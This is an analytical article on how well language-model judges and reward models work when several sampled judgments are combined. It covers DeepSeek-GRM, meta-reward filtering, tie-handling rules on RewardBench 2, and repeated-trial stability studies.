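If there is only one response, its score has to match the recorded label. The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the principles or the critique, so the judge can learn any principles that lead to the right ranking. Liu and colleagues also added a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model, to preserve the output format and prevent severe biases.

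The reward ignores the size of the gap between scores, so scores of 9 and 8 earn as much as scores of 10 and 1. Summing, however, gives a nine-point gap nine times the weight of a one-point gap, so the voting rule relies on margins that training never checked. Rewarding the margins directly may not solve this. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried a reward that grew with the gap between the better and worse responses' scores in *IRPM*, a method for training judges that score one response at a time. The judge kept pushing its scores toward the extremes even after it had the order right, and training collapsed.

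The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization, samples several judgments of the same example and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If the judgments are all right or all wrong, none is above average and the judge learns almost nothing from that example. Training therefore concentrates on examples where the judge's verdict varies from run to run. If training raises the judge's accuracy on an example from 40% of runs to 60%, the majority verdict changes from wrong to right. Adding more votes without training could not have produced that change.

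Reinforcement learning raised greedy accuracy from 68.8% to 69.9%. It also raised the accuracy of a judge whose fine-tuning data included none of the selected judgments, from 66.1% to 68.7%.

### What summing adds

Liu and colleagues sample k judgments from the trained judge at temperature 0.5, shuffling the responses each time, and choose the response with the highest total score.

They report the unweighted average of accuracy on four benchmarks. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs of responses that cover chat, safety and reasoning. PPE Preference has 10,200 pairs that people compared on the website Chatbot Arena. PPE Correctness has 12,700 pairs from tasks with checkable answers. RMB tests whether a reward model prefers helpful and harmless responses.

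| How the judge was run | Overall accuracy | Compared with one random sample | Compared with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample at temperature 0.5 | 67.9% | – | −2.0 |
| Greedy decoding | 69.9% | +2.0 | – |
| Sum of 8 samples | 70.6% | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| Sum of 32 samples | 71.0% | +3.1 | +1.1 |

The comparison with greedy decoding is more useful for most developers, since anyone limited to one run can choose temperature 0. Going from that single run to 32 sampled runs adds 1.1 percentage points, of which the last 24 runs contribute only 0.4.

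The results for 8 and 32 samples give a rough estimate of how accurate the judge's consensus would be with unlimited sampling. If the remaining shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of samples, the limit is about 71.1%. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, the limit is about 71.4%. Either way, the judge would still disagree with the benchmarks' labels on nearly 29% of the items. Some of that disagreement comes from doubtful labels and from people differing about which response is better, rather than from bias in the judge.

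The improvement over greedy decoding also varies between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Greedy decoding | Sum of 32 samples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 88.5% | +2.5 |
| PPE Preference | 64.7% | 65.3% | +0.6 |
| PPE Correctness | 59.8% | 60.4% | +0.6 |
| RMB | 69.0% | 69.7% | +0.7 |

Liu and colleagues report two RMB figures for 32 samples, of which 69.7% is consistent with their overall average. More than half of the total improvement comes from RewardBench. On the two PPE sets, a change of 0.6 points is only slightly larger than each score's standard error (0.4 to 0.5 points), although comparing two methods on the same items is more precise than those standard errors imply.

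Some of the improvement may come from shuffling the responses rather than from sampling the reasoning, since shuffling averages out position bias and a single greedy run can't. Running the greedy judge twice, once in each order, would show how much of the 1.1 points comes from shuffling.

#### Other judges gained less

Liu and colleagues measured how much four judges improved when eight samples were combined instead of using a single random sample. DeepSeek-GRM gained 2.7 points, and the version without reinforcement learning gained 1.5. A judge that only names the better of two responses gained 0.6. A Critique-out-Loud model, which writes a critique and then computes a number from it, gained 0.3.

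Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that their training makes sampling more effective. But the comparison may overstate DeepSeek-GRM's advantage, because each judge's gain is measured from its own single-sample score. A judge that loses more accuracy when it switches from greedy decoding to one random sample has more to recover. DeepSeek-GRM loses 2.0 points in that switch, so only 0.7 points of its 2.7-point gain are an improvement over a single greedy run.

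The poor result for pairwise voting may not generalize. *Judging in Latent Space* reports average accuracy over eight sets of comparisons for several judges that name the better response. Using five votes raised the average for a judge with 4 billion parameters from 64.5% to 67.0%. About two fifths of that gain came from one set that tests following precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%.

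#### Do the principles make voting work?

Liu and colleagues also trained a version of the judge that wrote no principles. It scored 67.5% with greedy decoding and 68.0% with eight samples, compared with 69.9% and 70.6% for the full judge. Writing principles therefore added 2.4 points with greedy decoding and 2.6 points with eight samples.

This suggests that principles mostly improve each judgment and do little to make voting more effective. Eight samples beat greedy decoding by 0.7 points with principles and by 0.5 without them. If voting worked mainly by collecting many perspectives, as Liu and colleagues suggest, removing the principles should have removed most of its benefit. (A critique can still bring in different perspectives without listing them first, so the test isn't conclusive.)

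The experiments by Hu and colleagues also suggest that much of the variety in a judge's criteria is noise. Training reduced the variance of their judge's scores across newly written criteria from 1.423 to 0.441 and raised its average accuracy on three benchmarks from 72.8% to 81.1%. When they gave the trained judge criteria from an earlier stage of training, the variance rose to 0.515 and accuracy fell to 80.0%. The later criteria may have been better as well as more consistent, but the judge showed no sign of losing anything valuable when its criteria became less varied.

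### Filtering samples with a meta reward model

A plain sum counts careless judgments as much as careful ones, so Liu and colleagues added the meta reward model, a scalar model, to filter out the careless ones.

Its training examples are judgments with a label ℓ, which is 1 if the judgment gave the best response the highest score and 0 if it didn't. If m is the model's estimate of the probability that a judgment is correct, training minimizes

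$$L = -\big[\ell \log m + (1-\ell)\log(1-m)\big]$$

This loss is small when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Some of the examples came from the unhinted sampling before fine-tuning. Others came from DeepSeek-GRM itself, so that the filter would learn to recognize that judge's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues use the meta reward model to rate every sample, then add up the judge's scores from the top-rated half. This raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.0% with eight samples and from 71.0% to 72.8% with 32. Eight samples with filtering therefore did better than 32 without it. The meta reward model has to process every judgment, but processing a text takes much less time than generating it.

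The number of samples kept made little difference, as long as it was more than one:

| Samples kept out of 32 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5% |
| 8 | 72.7% |
| 16 | 72.8% |
| All 32 (no filter) | 71.0% |

Even the single highest-rated judgment did better than the sum of all 32. The filter also makes mistakes, and combining several of its highest-rated judgments reduces the effect of those mistakes.

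Filtering can correct a wrong majority, which plain voting can't, as long as some of the samples are correct. Suppose 14 of 32 samples favor the better response and 18 favor the worse one, and for simplicity each sample counts as one vote. A filter that picked 16 samples at random would keep about seven correct and nine wrong, so the worse response would still win. A filter that detects some of the errors might keep ten correct and six wrong, and the better response would win.

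The extra information comes from the labeled examples. If the people who labeled them preferred long answers, for instance, the filter would learn to keep judgments that favor long answers.

It is also unclear what the filter has learned to detect. Its input includes the query and the responses as well as the judgment, so it could predict which response is better and keep the judgments that match its prediction. Filtering would then amount to combining the judge with an ordinary scalar reward model. Some of the results fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues trained a scalar model of the same size on similar data, and it scored 68.3% on PPE Preference and 66.7% on PPE Correctness, compared with 65.3% and 60.4% for the judge. The filter added 1.9 and 2.8 points on those two sets. On RMB, where the scalar model scored only 57.9%, the filter added 0.6. But the filter also added 1.9 points on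 RewardBench, where the scalar model was much weaker than the judge, so the filter probably detects some bad judgments too. Adding the scalar model's score directly to the judge's would be a good test.

### Problems with checkable answers

DeepSeek-GRM did worst on PPE Correctness, whose pairs come from five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following precise instructions. One response in each pair is right and the other is wrong, so guessing would score 50%. The model scored 59.5% with a single random sample and 60.4% when the rewards from 32 samples were summed.

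The judge's consensus over 32 samples scores only 0.9 points higher than a single sample. The judge may usually repeat its first verdict, or voting may correct its verdicts on some pairs and make almost as many others wrong. The average gain isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The judge scored 91.6% when it was given a reference answer to compare the responses with. The reference improved its score far more than sampling 31 extra judgments without one. The judge could therefore tell which response was right once it knew the answer, but it usually couldn't work out the answer itself. Comparing a response with a reference is much easier than checking a solution, so the 91.6% doesn't show that the judge follows the reasoning in the responses.

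The 66.7% from the scalar model is harder to explain, since that model writes out no reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of correct responses, while a generative judge has to reason to a verdict and often isn't capable enough. They expect longer reasoning and reference answers to help the generative judge.

Results from later judges support the view that the limitation was this judge's ability, not sampling itself. The judge from Song and colleagues, built on the newer Qwen3-32B, scored 70.0% on PPE Correctness with one score per response, 74.5% with the mean of two and 77.3% with the mean of eight. The judge from Hu and colleagues has only 4 billion parameters, but its score rose from 69.7% to 75.0% with four samples. Averaging helps a judge reach the right answer when it can solve the problem in most of its runs, but DeepSeek-GRM probably couldn't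 do that for enough of the problems.

The gain for the 4-billion-parameter judge may come partly from how the benchmark counts ties. Hu and colleagues note that averaging helped most on benchmarks with no special rule for ties, including this one. If a tie counts as an error, even breaking it at random raises accuracy. Song and colleagues give half credit for a tie, so their 7.3-point gain doesn't have this problem.

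### Sampling compared with a larger model

Liu and colleagues also argue that sampling can help more than using a larger judge. They applied rejective fine-tuning to several larger models, up to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, and compared them with DeepSeek-GRM-27B on RewardBench. With 32 samples, the 27-billion-parameter judge roughly matched one greedy run of the largest model. With the meta reward model, it did better using only eight samples.

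The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because only the smaller judge went through reinforcement learning. That training raised its greedy accuracy on RewardBench from 84.5% to 86.0%, and summing 32 samples raised it further to 88.5%. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for 1.5 points of the sampled judge's four-point lead over the version trained the same way as the large models. If the largest model had gained as much from reinforcement learning, it would have been ahead again. The filtered results also depend on a second trained model that the larger judges didn't use.

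RewardBench is also the benchmark where sampling helped most. The sum of 32 samples beat greedy decoding by 2.5 points there, and by no more than 0.7 points on any of the other three benchmarks.

Parameter counts also make the sampled judge's computation look smaller than it is. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Gemma-2-27B uses all 27 billion. For judgments of equal length, 32 runs of the smaller judge therefore take about 23 times as much computation as one run of the larger one, and even eight runs take nearly six times as much. The smaller judge does need far less memory, which matters to a developer who can't host a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, and its judgments can be run in parallel.

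Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 300 RewardBench items. It did worse than a fine-tuned judge with 236 billion parameters, and they conclude that long reasoning doesn't help much with general judging. The evidence for this is limited, because the standard error with 300 items is about two points and DeepSeek-R1 wasn't trained as a judge.

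### Scoring a single response

A reward model sometimes has to decide whether a response is acceptable without comparing it to another. Liu and colleagues tested this with ReaLMistake, a set of responses that experts had checked for errors. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen flawed one. Guessing gives 50%. Repeated sampling raised DeepSeek-GRM's result from 72.2% to 74.4%.

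This test depends on scores from different queries being comparable, so a strict run on one query and a lenient run on another can put a flawed response above a correct one. Averaging reduces that noise, and shuffling can't explain the improvement because the order of responses doesn't matter here. But averaging doesn't help if the judge is always stricter about one kind of query than another.

### Later judges that average their scores

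Song et al. and Hu et al. both cite DeepSeek-GRM and average several scores in much the same way. Each study trained a new judge and had it score responses in separate calls, so neither is a replication. Both found larger gains than DeepSeek-GRM did, with fewer samples. Song et al.'s 32-billion-parameter judge reached 77.2% over four benchmarks with one score per response, 79.6% with two and 81.4% with eight. Hu et al.'s judge reached 77.4% over five benchmarks with one score, 79.2% with two and 80.2% with four.

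Song and colleagues point out that their judge gained 4.2 points on RewardBench and PPE from eight samples, while DeepSeek-GRM gained 2.2 from 32. Their judge isn't necessarily the better one to sample from, because its scores probably contained more noise for averaging to remove. They sampled at temperature 1.0 instead of 0.5, and strictness can vary between separate calls.

They attribute much of the gain to ties. Their judge gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of comparisons with one sample, 2.3% with two and 0.47% with eight. A tie earns half credit, so breaking one correctly gains the other half, and breaking one wrongly loses the half already earned. Eight samples broke ties in about 7.7% of comparisons. Even if all of them had been broken correctly, accuracy would have risen by 3.9 percentage points, slightly less than the 4.2 they observed.

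Wang and colleagues found that when the most frequent scores tied, the mean favored the better response in only about 70% of cases. At that rate, breaking ties would explain only about 1.5 of the 4.2 points. The rest would have to come from pairs that the judge ranked incorrectly with one sample and correctly with eight.

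## Benchmark experiments with other judges as the number of samples grows

General-purpose models seem to gain much more from repeated scoring than DeepSeek-GRM did. On one benchmark, averaging eight scores per response raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by almost ten percentage points and the accuracy of a much smaller model in the same family by 19. But the benchmark counted every tie as a mistake, and GPT-5.4 often gave its top score to more than one response. Most of its gain may come from breaking ties, and breaking them at random could have worked almost as well.

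### GPT-5.4 and Claude on RewardBench 2

Lail ran the test first, and Lail and Markham later added Anthropic's Claude models (*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, 2026). The test's 1,753 items cover factuality, focus (staying on topic), mathematics, precise instruction following and safety. Each item has one correct response and three wrong ones. The judge writes a short explanation and then a score for each response separately, and the response with the highest mean score wins. The main runs used temperature 1 with the models' extended reasoning switched off.

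| Judge | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 | k = 7 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 79.4% | 80.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 76.8% | 77.1% | 77.7% | 78.6% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 68.1% | 69.6% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 71.4% |

For all three models, three samples gave a little over two thirds of the gain from eight. GPT-5.4 would probably keep improving slowly with more than eight. If its remaining shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of samples, the results for four and eight samples imply a limit of 83.6%. A shortfall proportional to 1/√k fits the results for one to three samples better and implies a limit of 86.6%. Either way, the judge's consensus would still be wrong on roughly one item in seven.

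The remaining errors are concentrated in precise instruction following, where GPT-5.4's score rose from 34.0% to only 44.7%. This category tests rules such as answering without the letter "u". *RewardBench 2* uses programs to check which response obeys the rule, so doubtful labels can't explain much of the failure. The judge can't reliably make this check itself, and asking it eight times doesn't help enough. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, scored 64.4% in the same category with eight samples.

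### How much of the gain is tie-breaking

Lail and Markham count an item as correct only if the correct response alone has the highest mean score. For GPT-5.4, Lail counted 353 ties (20.4% of the items) with one sample and 77 (4.5%) with eight.

The paper's definition of a tie is slightly unclear, but its figures make sense if a tie means a tie for first place. At one point the paper describes a tie with eight samples as all four means matching. The count can't be measuring that, because only 7.9% of the items would be left for every other kind of failure, including two-way and three-way ties. Counting ties for any place wouldn't fit either, since four whole-number scores will often include a match somewhere.

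On that reading, GPT-5.4 picked a wrong response outright on 7.9% of the items with one sample and on 14.0% with eight. Averaging reduced the share of ties by 15.9 points. If nothing else changed, 9.8 of those points became correct and 6.1 became wrong, so about 62% of the broken ties went to the correct response.

A coin flip would break a two-way tie correctly half the time. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on how much credit a tie earns:

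| Credit for each tie | One sample | Eight samples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% | +9.8 |
| One quarter | 76.8% | 82.6% | +5.8 |
| One third | 78.5% | 83.0% | +4.5 |
| One half | 81.9% | 83.8% | +1.9 |

If every tie is between the correct response and one other, a single run with random tie-breaking would score 81.9% on average, slightly above the score for eight runs under the strict rule.

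The benchmark's own rule falls between these rows. When a judge rates responses separately, *RewardBench 2* gives half a point if the correct response ties with one other for the top score, 0.33 for a three-way tie and 0.25 for a four-way tie. A tie between wrong responses scores zero. Under this rule the gain is probably between two and six points, or somewhat more if many ties left out the correct response. Fractional scores appear in only about 2% of the item-level *RewardBench 2* results published by Stanford's AIMS Lab, partly because the results include many scalar reward models, which almost never tie.

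The strict rule has some basis in the dataset page, where Ai2, the research institute that led work on the benchmark, describes success as the correct response outscoring all three others. The strict rule and the partial-credit rule give practically the same result for a scalar model, but they can differ by as much as ten points for a judge that gives whole-number scores. The 71.7% for one run of GPT-5.4 therefore isn't comparable with scores that include partial credit.

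Which rule is more useful depends on what happens after a tie. If the developer must still choose one of the four responses, partial credit gives a better idea of the result. The strict rule makes more sense if the developer discards tied items or sends them to a human. But then the harm done by a wrong winner matters too, and averaging increased the number of wrong winners.

The low noise in the scores also suggests that ties are the main problem. Across repeated runs, a response's scores had an average standard deviation of about 0.3 points, roughly the spread of seven 7s and one 8. Noise this small will rarely reverse a two-point gap between responses, but it can easily break a tie, because one extra point in one of eight runs can be enough for a response to win the eight-sample comparison.

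### Temperature

GPT-5.4's accuracy with one sample was between 71% and 73% at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Its accuracy fell by 0.8 points between temperature 0 and temperature 1, which is within the margin of error, while DeepSeek-GRM's fell by two points between greedy decoding and random sampling. Eight samples at temperature 1 were nine points more accurate than one sample at temperature 0, so the choice of single-sample baseline makes little difference here.

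The benefit of averaging depended on temperature. Eight samples raised accuracy by 9.8 points at temperature 1 and by 4.6 points, from 72.5% to 77.1%, at temperature 0. Outputs still varied at temperature 0, although in principle they should have been identical and averaging should have added nothing. Lail and Markham suggest that the variation comes from the lack of a fixed random seed and from floating-point arithmetic on graphics processors, where tiny rounding differences can change which token ranks highest.

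This shows that temperature 0 does not necessarily make a judge repeatable. It is weaker evidence that averaging improves judgment, because the strict tie rule rewards even very slight variation. If two responses each get a 7 in the first seven runs and only one of them gets an 8 in the last run, their averages differ and the tie is broken.

### Judge size and cost

Mini gained 14.4 points and nano gained 19.1, compared with 9.8 for the larger GPT-5.4. The smaller models had more room to improve. They may also have tied more often, in which case the strict rule exaggerates the difference.

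Requesting all the samples in one call means paying for the input only once, so eight samples from GPT-5.4 cost 5.0 times as much as one. That ratio implies that each extra sample adds about 57% of the price of a single-sample judgment, so three samples cost about 2.1 times as much as one. Going from one sample to three adds 6.7 points for an extra 1.1 times or so the single-sample price, and going from three to eight adds another 3.1 points for about 2.9 times that price.

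| Judge and number of samples | Accuracy | Cost per item (one sample from GPT-5.4 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 1 | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, 8 | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 8 | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, 8 | 71.4% | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1 | 72.3% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8 | 82.7% | 5.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 8 | 84.8% | 1.3 |

Ties also weaken the evidence that eight samples from a cheap model are much better value than one sample from an expensive model. With half credit for ties, one sample from GPT-5.4 would score up to 81.9%, and mini would need to gain 2.7 points from its own remaining ties to match it. The results for Haiku are more convincing because it was compared with the larger Sonnet using the same number of samples and the same tie rule. Haiku scored higher at about a quarter of the price.

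Training a reward model can help more than sampling a general-purpose model. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, ranks first in the results that *RewardBench 2* reports. Its scores average about 89% when weighted by the number of items in the five categories, which is higher than any of the sampled judges, and it needs only one run. The sampled judges are more flexible, since a developer can change the judging criteria by editing the prompt.

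#### Does a small judge converge on a large one?

More sampling makes a small judge agree more with a large one, up to a point. Lail and Markham compared the winners mini picked with those GPT-5.4 picked using eight samples. The two judges agreed on 65.1% of items when mini used one sample, 75.0% when it used three and 78.7% when it used eight. Nano's agreement with GPT-5.4 rose from about 50% to about 70%.

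The paper describes mini's agreement with GPT-5.4 as reaching a plateau, although it was still rising slightly. A shortfall proportional to 1/k fits all the published figures to within about a point and implies a limit of about 81%, so the two judges would still disagree on almost a fifth of the items with unlimited samples from mini. Some of that disagreement is probably noise in GPT-5.4's eight-sample verdicts, which more samples from mini couldn't remove. Lail and Markham say that their data can't separate this noise from a systematic difference between the judges.

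Some of the two judges' agreement comes from making the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, two judges with these accuracies would pick the same winner on only about 66% of the items. They share many strengths and weaknesses, so combining them adds less than their accuracies suggest. A weighted blend of their scores reached 80.2% on held-out items, no better than the 81.5% from GPT-5.4 alone.

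### Better prompts and extra samples

Lail and Markham also added one sentence to the prompt about what matters in each category, such as valid reasoning and a correct final answer in mathematics. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3.0 points with one sample and by 2.1 points with eight. They also showed the judge another response that already had a score. Depending on the example, this added 0.7 to 2.1 points with one sample, but with eight samples the change was between −0.5 and +0.2 points.

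The difference suggests that the scored example mostly helps with the same problem as averaging, so it becomes redundant once there are eight samples. It also suggests that the added sentence changes the judge's consensus, which more samples can't do.

The added sentence did not always improve the consensus. With eight samples, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy in mathematics from 74.9% to 79.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet's from 89.0% to 75.3%. The category has only 183 items, but a drop of almost 14 points is too large to be chance. Claude Haiku's mathematics accuracy barely changed (90.2% to 89.6%), and its overall accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.8%, the best result in the study. Developers who add instructions should check them against labeled examples for each model, because averaging preserves harmful effects as well as helpful ones.

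Measuring how much repeated scores vary, and taking more samples in the uncertain cases, worked poorly. A score's variance predicted errors only slightly better than chance. A randomly chosen wrong judgment had higher variance than a randomly chosen right one about 60% of the time, so many of the judge's mistakes evidently recur across runs. When Lail and Markham used mini's variance to decide how many GPT-5.4 samples each response should get, with an average of at most two, accuracy was 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost, compared with 79.2% at 1.2 times the baseline cost for sampling mini eight times.

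### The mean, the most frequent score and written reasoning

Averaging seems to do more than break ties at random. Wang and colleagues use a fairer scoring rule that gives half credit for ties, so random tie-breaking would gain nothing on average, yet the mean score still beats the most probable score. They compute the mean from token probabilities. For a judge that writes only a number, this mean stands in for the average of unlimited samples at temperature 1, and greedy decoding gives the most probable score. The mean's lead is therefore the most that averaging could add to one greedy run.

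| Judge on RewardBench | Most probable score, with reasoning | Mean, with reasoning | Most probable score, no reasoning | Mean, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Without written reasoning, the mean added 4.0 points for GPT-4o and between 7.1 and 9.4 for the three smaller judges. So weaker models also benefit more than stronger ones under a scoring rule that penalizes ties less heavily.

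Almost all of this gain still comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable scores tie 17% of the time, and the mean is 72% accurate on those ties. Since ties already earn half credit, breaking them adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B gives about 6.7 of 7.1 points. When the most probable scores did not tie, they were about as accurate as the mean. The judge's less probable scores contain information about which response is better, and rounding to a single whole number discards it.

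The largest gains were on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which covers mathematics and code. When the judges wrote no reasoning, taking the mean raised accuracy there from 80.3% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 64.8% to 81.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Asking the judge to explain itself before scoring made the mean score less accurate. Averaged over the four judges in the table, removing the explanation raised the accuracy of the mean by 6.5 points, but raised the accuracy of the most probable score by only 1.4 points. Across all the tests in which judges gave scores, the mean did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. Wang and colleagues attribute this to scores being less spread out after the judge writes out its reasoning.

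These results don't show that written reasoning harms a judge sampled many times, because Wang and colleagues generated only one explanation per judgment, with greedy decoding. Sampling several explanations would restore some of the lost variation. GPT-5.4 wrote an explanation before each score on RewardBench 2 and still gained from averaging.

Reasoning also mattered more when the judge chose between two responses without scoring them. On MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% when it had to choose without an explanation and the two response orders were averaged. A small model may need to write out its reasoning before it can compare two long texts.

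Results from 2024 models also don't settle the question for newer models that reason at length. Lail and Markham point out that reasoning reduces variation, so it could replace some of the benefit of repeated sampling while making each call more expensive. Comparing one long run of a reasoning judge with several short runs at the same total cost would show which is the better use of the money.

### Voting without written evaluations

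A judge may be able to vary its reasoning without writing any of it down. *Judging in Latent Space* introduces LatentGRM, which replaces a written evaluation with a much shorter series of internal states. Each state is a weighted mixture of token representations that is fed directly back into the model. Random noise in the weights makes every run different and can change what the judge takes into account. The judge then gives its verdict by greedy decoding, which adds no further randomness.

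The comparison judge, Rubric-RM, writes its evaluation in words. It has the same training data and base models as the judge it is compared with, and both receive the same list of criteria for each item.

| Judge with 8 billion parameters | One vote | Five votes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written evaluation | 65.0% | 68.1% | +3.1 |
| Internal states | 66.7% | 69.0% | +2.3 |

These are averages over eight sets of comparisons. On the difficult chat set, voting barely helped a judge that gives only a verdict, but five votes raised LatentGRM from 70.5% to 73.0% and the written judge from 69.8% to 70.5%. Varied reasoning seems to make voting more useful, whether or not a person can read the reasoning.

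The gains also show that voting can help when the criteria stay the same in every run. DeepSeek-GRM's developers credit varied criteria for part of the benefit of sampling, but here the list is fixed and only the judge's application of it varies.

More than half of the written judge's average gain comes from one set, precise instruction following, where its accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.0%. It gained an average of 1.7 points on the other seven sets. The initial 31.9% is well below the 50% that guessing would give on a single pair, so an item probably counts as correct only if the right response beats all three wrong ones. That rule would magnify small improvements in pairwise accuracy. If the three comparisons were independent, raising the accuracy of each from 68% to 77% would raise the chance of winning all three from 31% to 46%.

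LatentGRM's main advantage is speed. With five votes each, it took between a sixth and a seventh of the written judge's time on the four sets where *Judging in Latent Space* measured time. If the written judge's time grows in proportion to the number of votes, five votes from LatentGRM take less time than one written evaluation. The disadvantage is that nobody can read LatentGRM's reasoning directly. A separate model can reconstruct an evaluation from the internal states, but a plausible reconstruction may not match what determined the verdict.

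### Sampling checks of each step

Repeated sampling may be more useful when each run can add new evidence. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to check mathematical solutions one step at a time. For each step, the judge writes an analysis and a short Python program, runs the program, and reads the output before answering "Yes" or "No". The reward for a step is the average probability of "Yes" over N such checks, and the step passes if this average is above one half.

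When the judge checks an answer only in writing, it can make the same arithmetic mistake every time. Running a program can expose that mistake, although a program that tests the wrong thing will confirm a wrong conclusion. The method can therefore change the judge's consensus as well as reduce the noise around it.

On ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find errors in mathematical solutions, the 7-billion-parameter version beat every earlier model of its kind with fewer than 72 billion parameters. With repeated sampling, it also beat a 72-billion-parameter model, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4o. The comparisons with larger models combine the effects of sampling, specialized training and code execution, so they don't show how much sampling would help a judge that only writes text.

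### Sampling scores from a diffusion model

A reward model can also produce varied scores without generating any text. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces the final layer of a scalar reward model with a small diffusion model, the kind of network many image generators use. A language model reads the prompt and response once and turns them into a list of numbers. Guided by those numbers, the diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a score remains. Starting again from different noise gives another score.

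Extra samples take little compute because the language model doesn't have to run again, but they all depend on its single pass over the response. If the model misses a factual error in that pass, more samples won't reveal it, whereas a judge that writes a new critique each time might catch the error in some of its runs.

Wang, He and colleagues instead want the spread of the judge's scores to reflect disagreement between people, who may judge the same response by different standards. In tests with repeated human ratings, the distribution of the judge's scores tended to have more separate peaks when people disagreed more, and averaging the samples hides those peaks.

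The mean may be the least interesting thing to compute from such a model, because an ordinary scalar model can learn to predict an average in one run. The spread provides extra information, which a developer can use to hold back uncertain decisions or to prefer responses whose low scores aren't too low. Wang, He and colleagues report that both uses improved the reward model's decisions.

One version of the model learned from pairs of responses in which people had only marked the better one. These pairs contain no scores, so training assigned the two responses artificial targets one point apart. The spread of this version's scores can show how consistently people preferred a type of response, but the distances between scores depend partly on the chosen targets.

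### Gains compared across studies

The studies differ in their benchmarks, baselines and treatment of ties, so a larger gain in one study doesn't mean that its judge benefits more from sampling. The table includes the judges from Song and colleagues and from Hu and colleagues for comparison. The two rows marked "all" represent unlimited samples, using a mean calculated from the judge's probabilities for every score.

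| Study and judge | Samples | Baseline accuracy | Gain in points | Treatment of ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lail and Markham, GPT-5.4 | 8 | 71.7%, one sample at temperature 1 | +9.8 | Wrong |
| Lail and Markham, GPT-5.4 | 8 | 72.5%, one sample at temperature 0 | +4.6 | Wrong |
| Lail and Markham, GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | 64.8%, one sample at temperature 1 | +14.4 | Wrong |
| Lail and Markham, GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 52.3%, one sample at temperature 1 | +19.1 | Wrong |
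| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o without reasoning | All | 84.0%, most probable score | +4.0 | Half credit |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B without reasoning | All | 72.2%, most probable score | +7.1 | Half credit |
| *Judging in Latent Space*, written evaluation, 8B | 5 | 65.0%, one vote | +3.1 | None with an odd number of votes |
| *Judging in Latent Space*, internal states, 8B | 5 | 66.7%, one vote | +2.3 | None with an odd number of votes |
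| Song and colleagues, 32B | 8 | 77.2%, one sample at temperature 1 | +4.2 | Half credit |
| Hu and colleagues, 4B | 4 | 77.4%, one sample | +2.8 | Depends on the benchmark |

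## Repeated-trial studies of when a judge's verdict settles

In a repeated-trial study, researchers give one judge the same input many times and record how often the verdict changes. They take the most common verdict across all the runs as the reference, then check how often a vote over fewer runs, such as three or eleven, gives the same result. The method doesn't require known correct answers, so it works on any task. But it measures only stability, so a judge that picks the worse response in every run gets a perfect score.

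These studies find that one run is enough for most comparisons, but 50 are too few for some. Giving every comparison the same number of runs is therefore wasteful, and several methods shift runs from stable comparisons to unstable ones.

### Fifty runs of the same comparison

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used 29 tasks from ten categories, including coding, writing and ethics. Each task came with two good responses, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times in random order and scored each response separately 50 times, all at temperature 1.

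The flip rate is the share of runs that disagree with the most common verdict:

$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A,\, n_B,\, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

Here N is the number of runs, and the other terms count the verdicts for A, B and a tie. A judge that picks A 40 times, picks B eight times and calls a tie twice has a flip rate of 20%.

The flip rate averaged 13.6%, but few questions were close to that average. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about three in ten questions never flipped. Another 28% had flip rates above 20%. The highest was 56%, meaning the most common verdict appeared in only 44% of the runs, which is possible because a tie counts as a third outcome.

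A single run matched the most common verdict across 50 runs 86.6% of the time. This figure is one minus the flip rate, so it isn't a separate finding.

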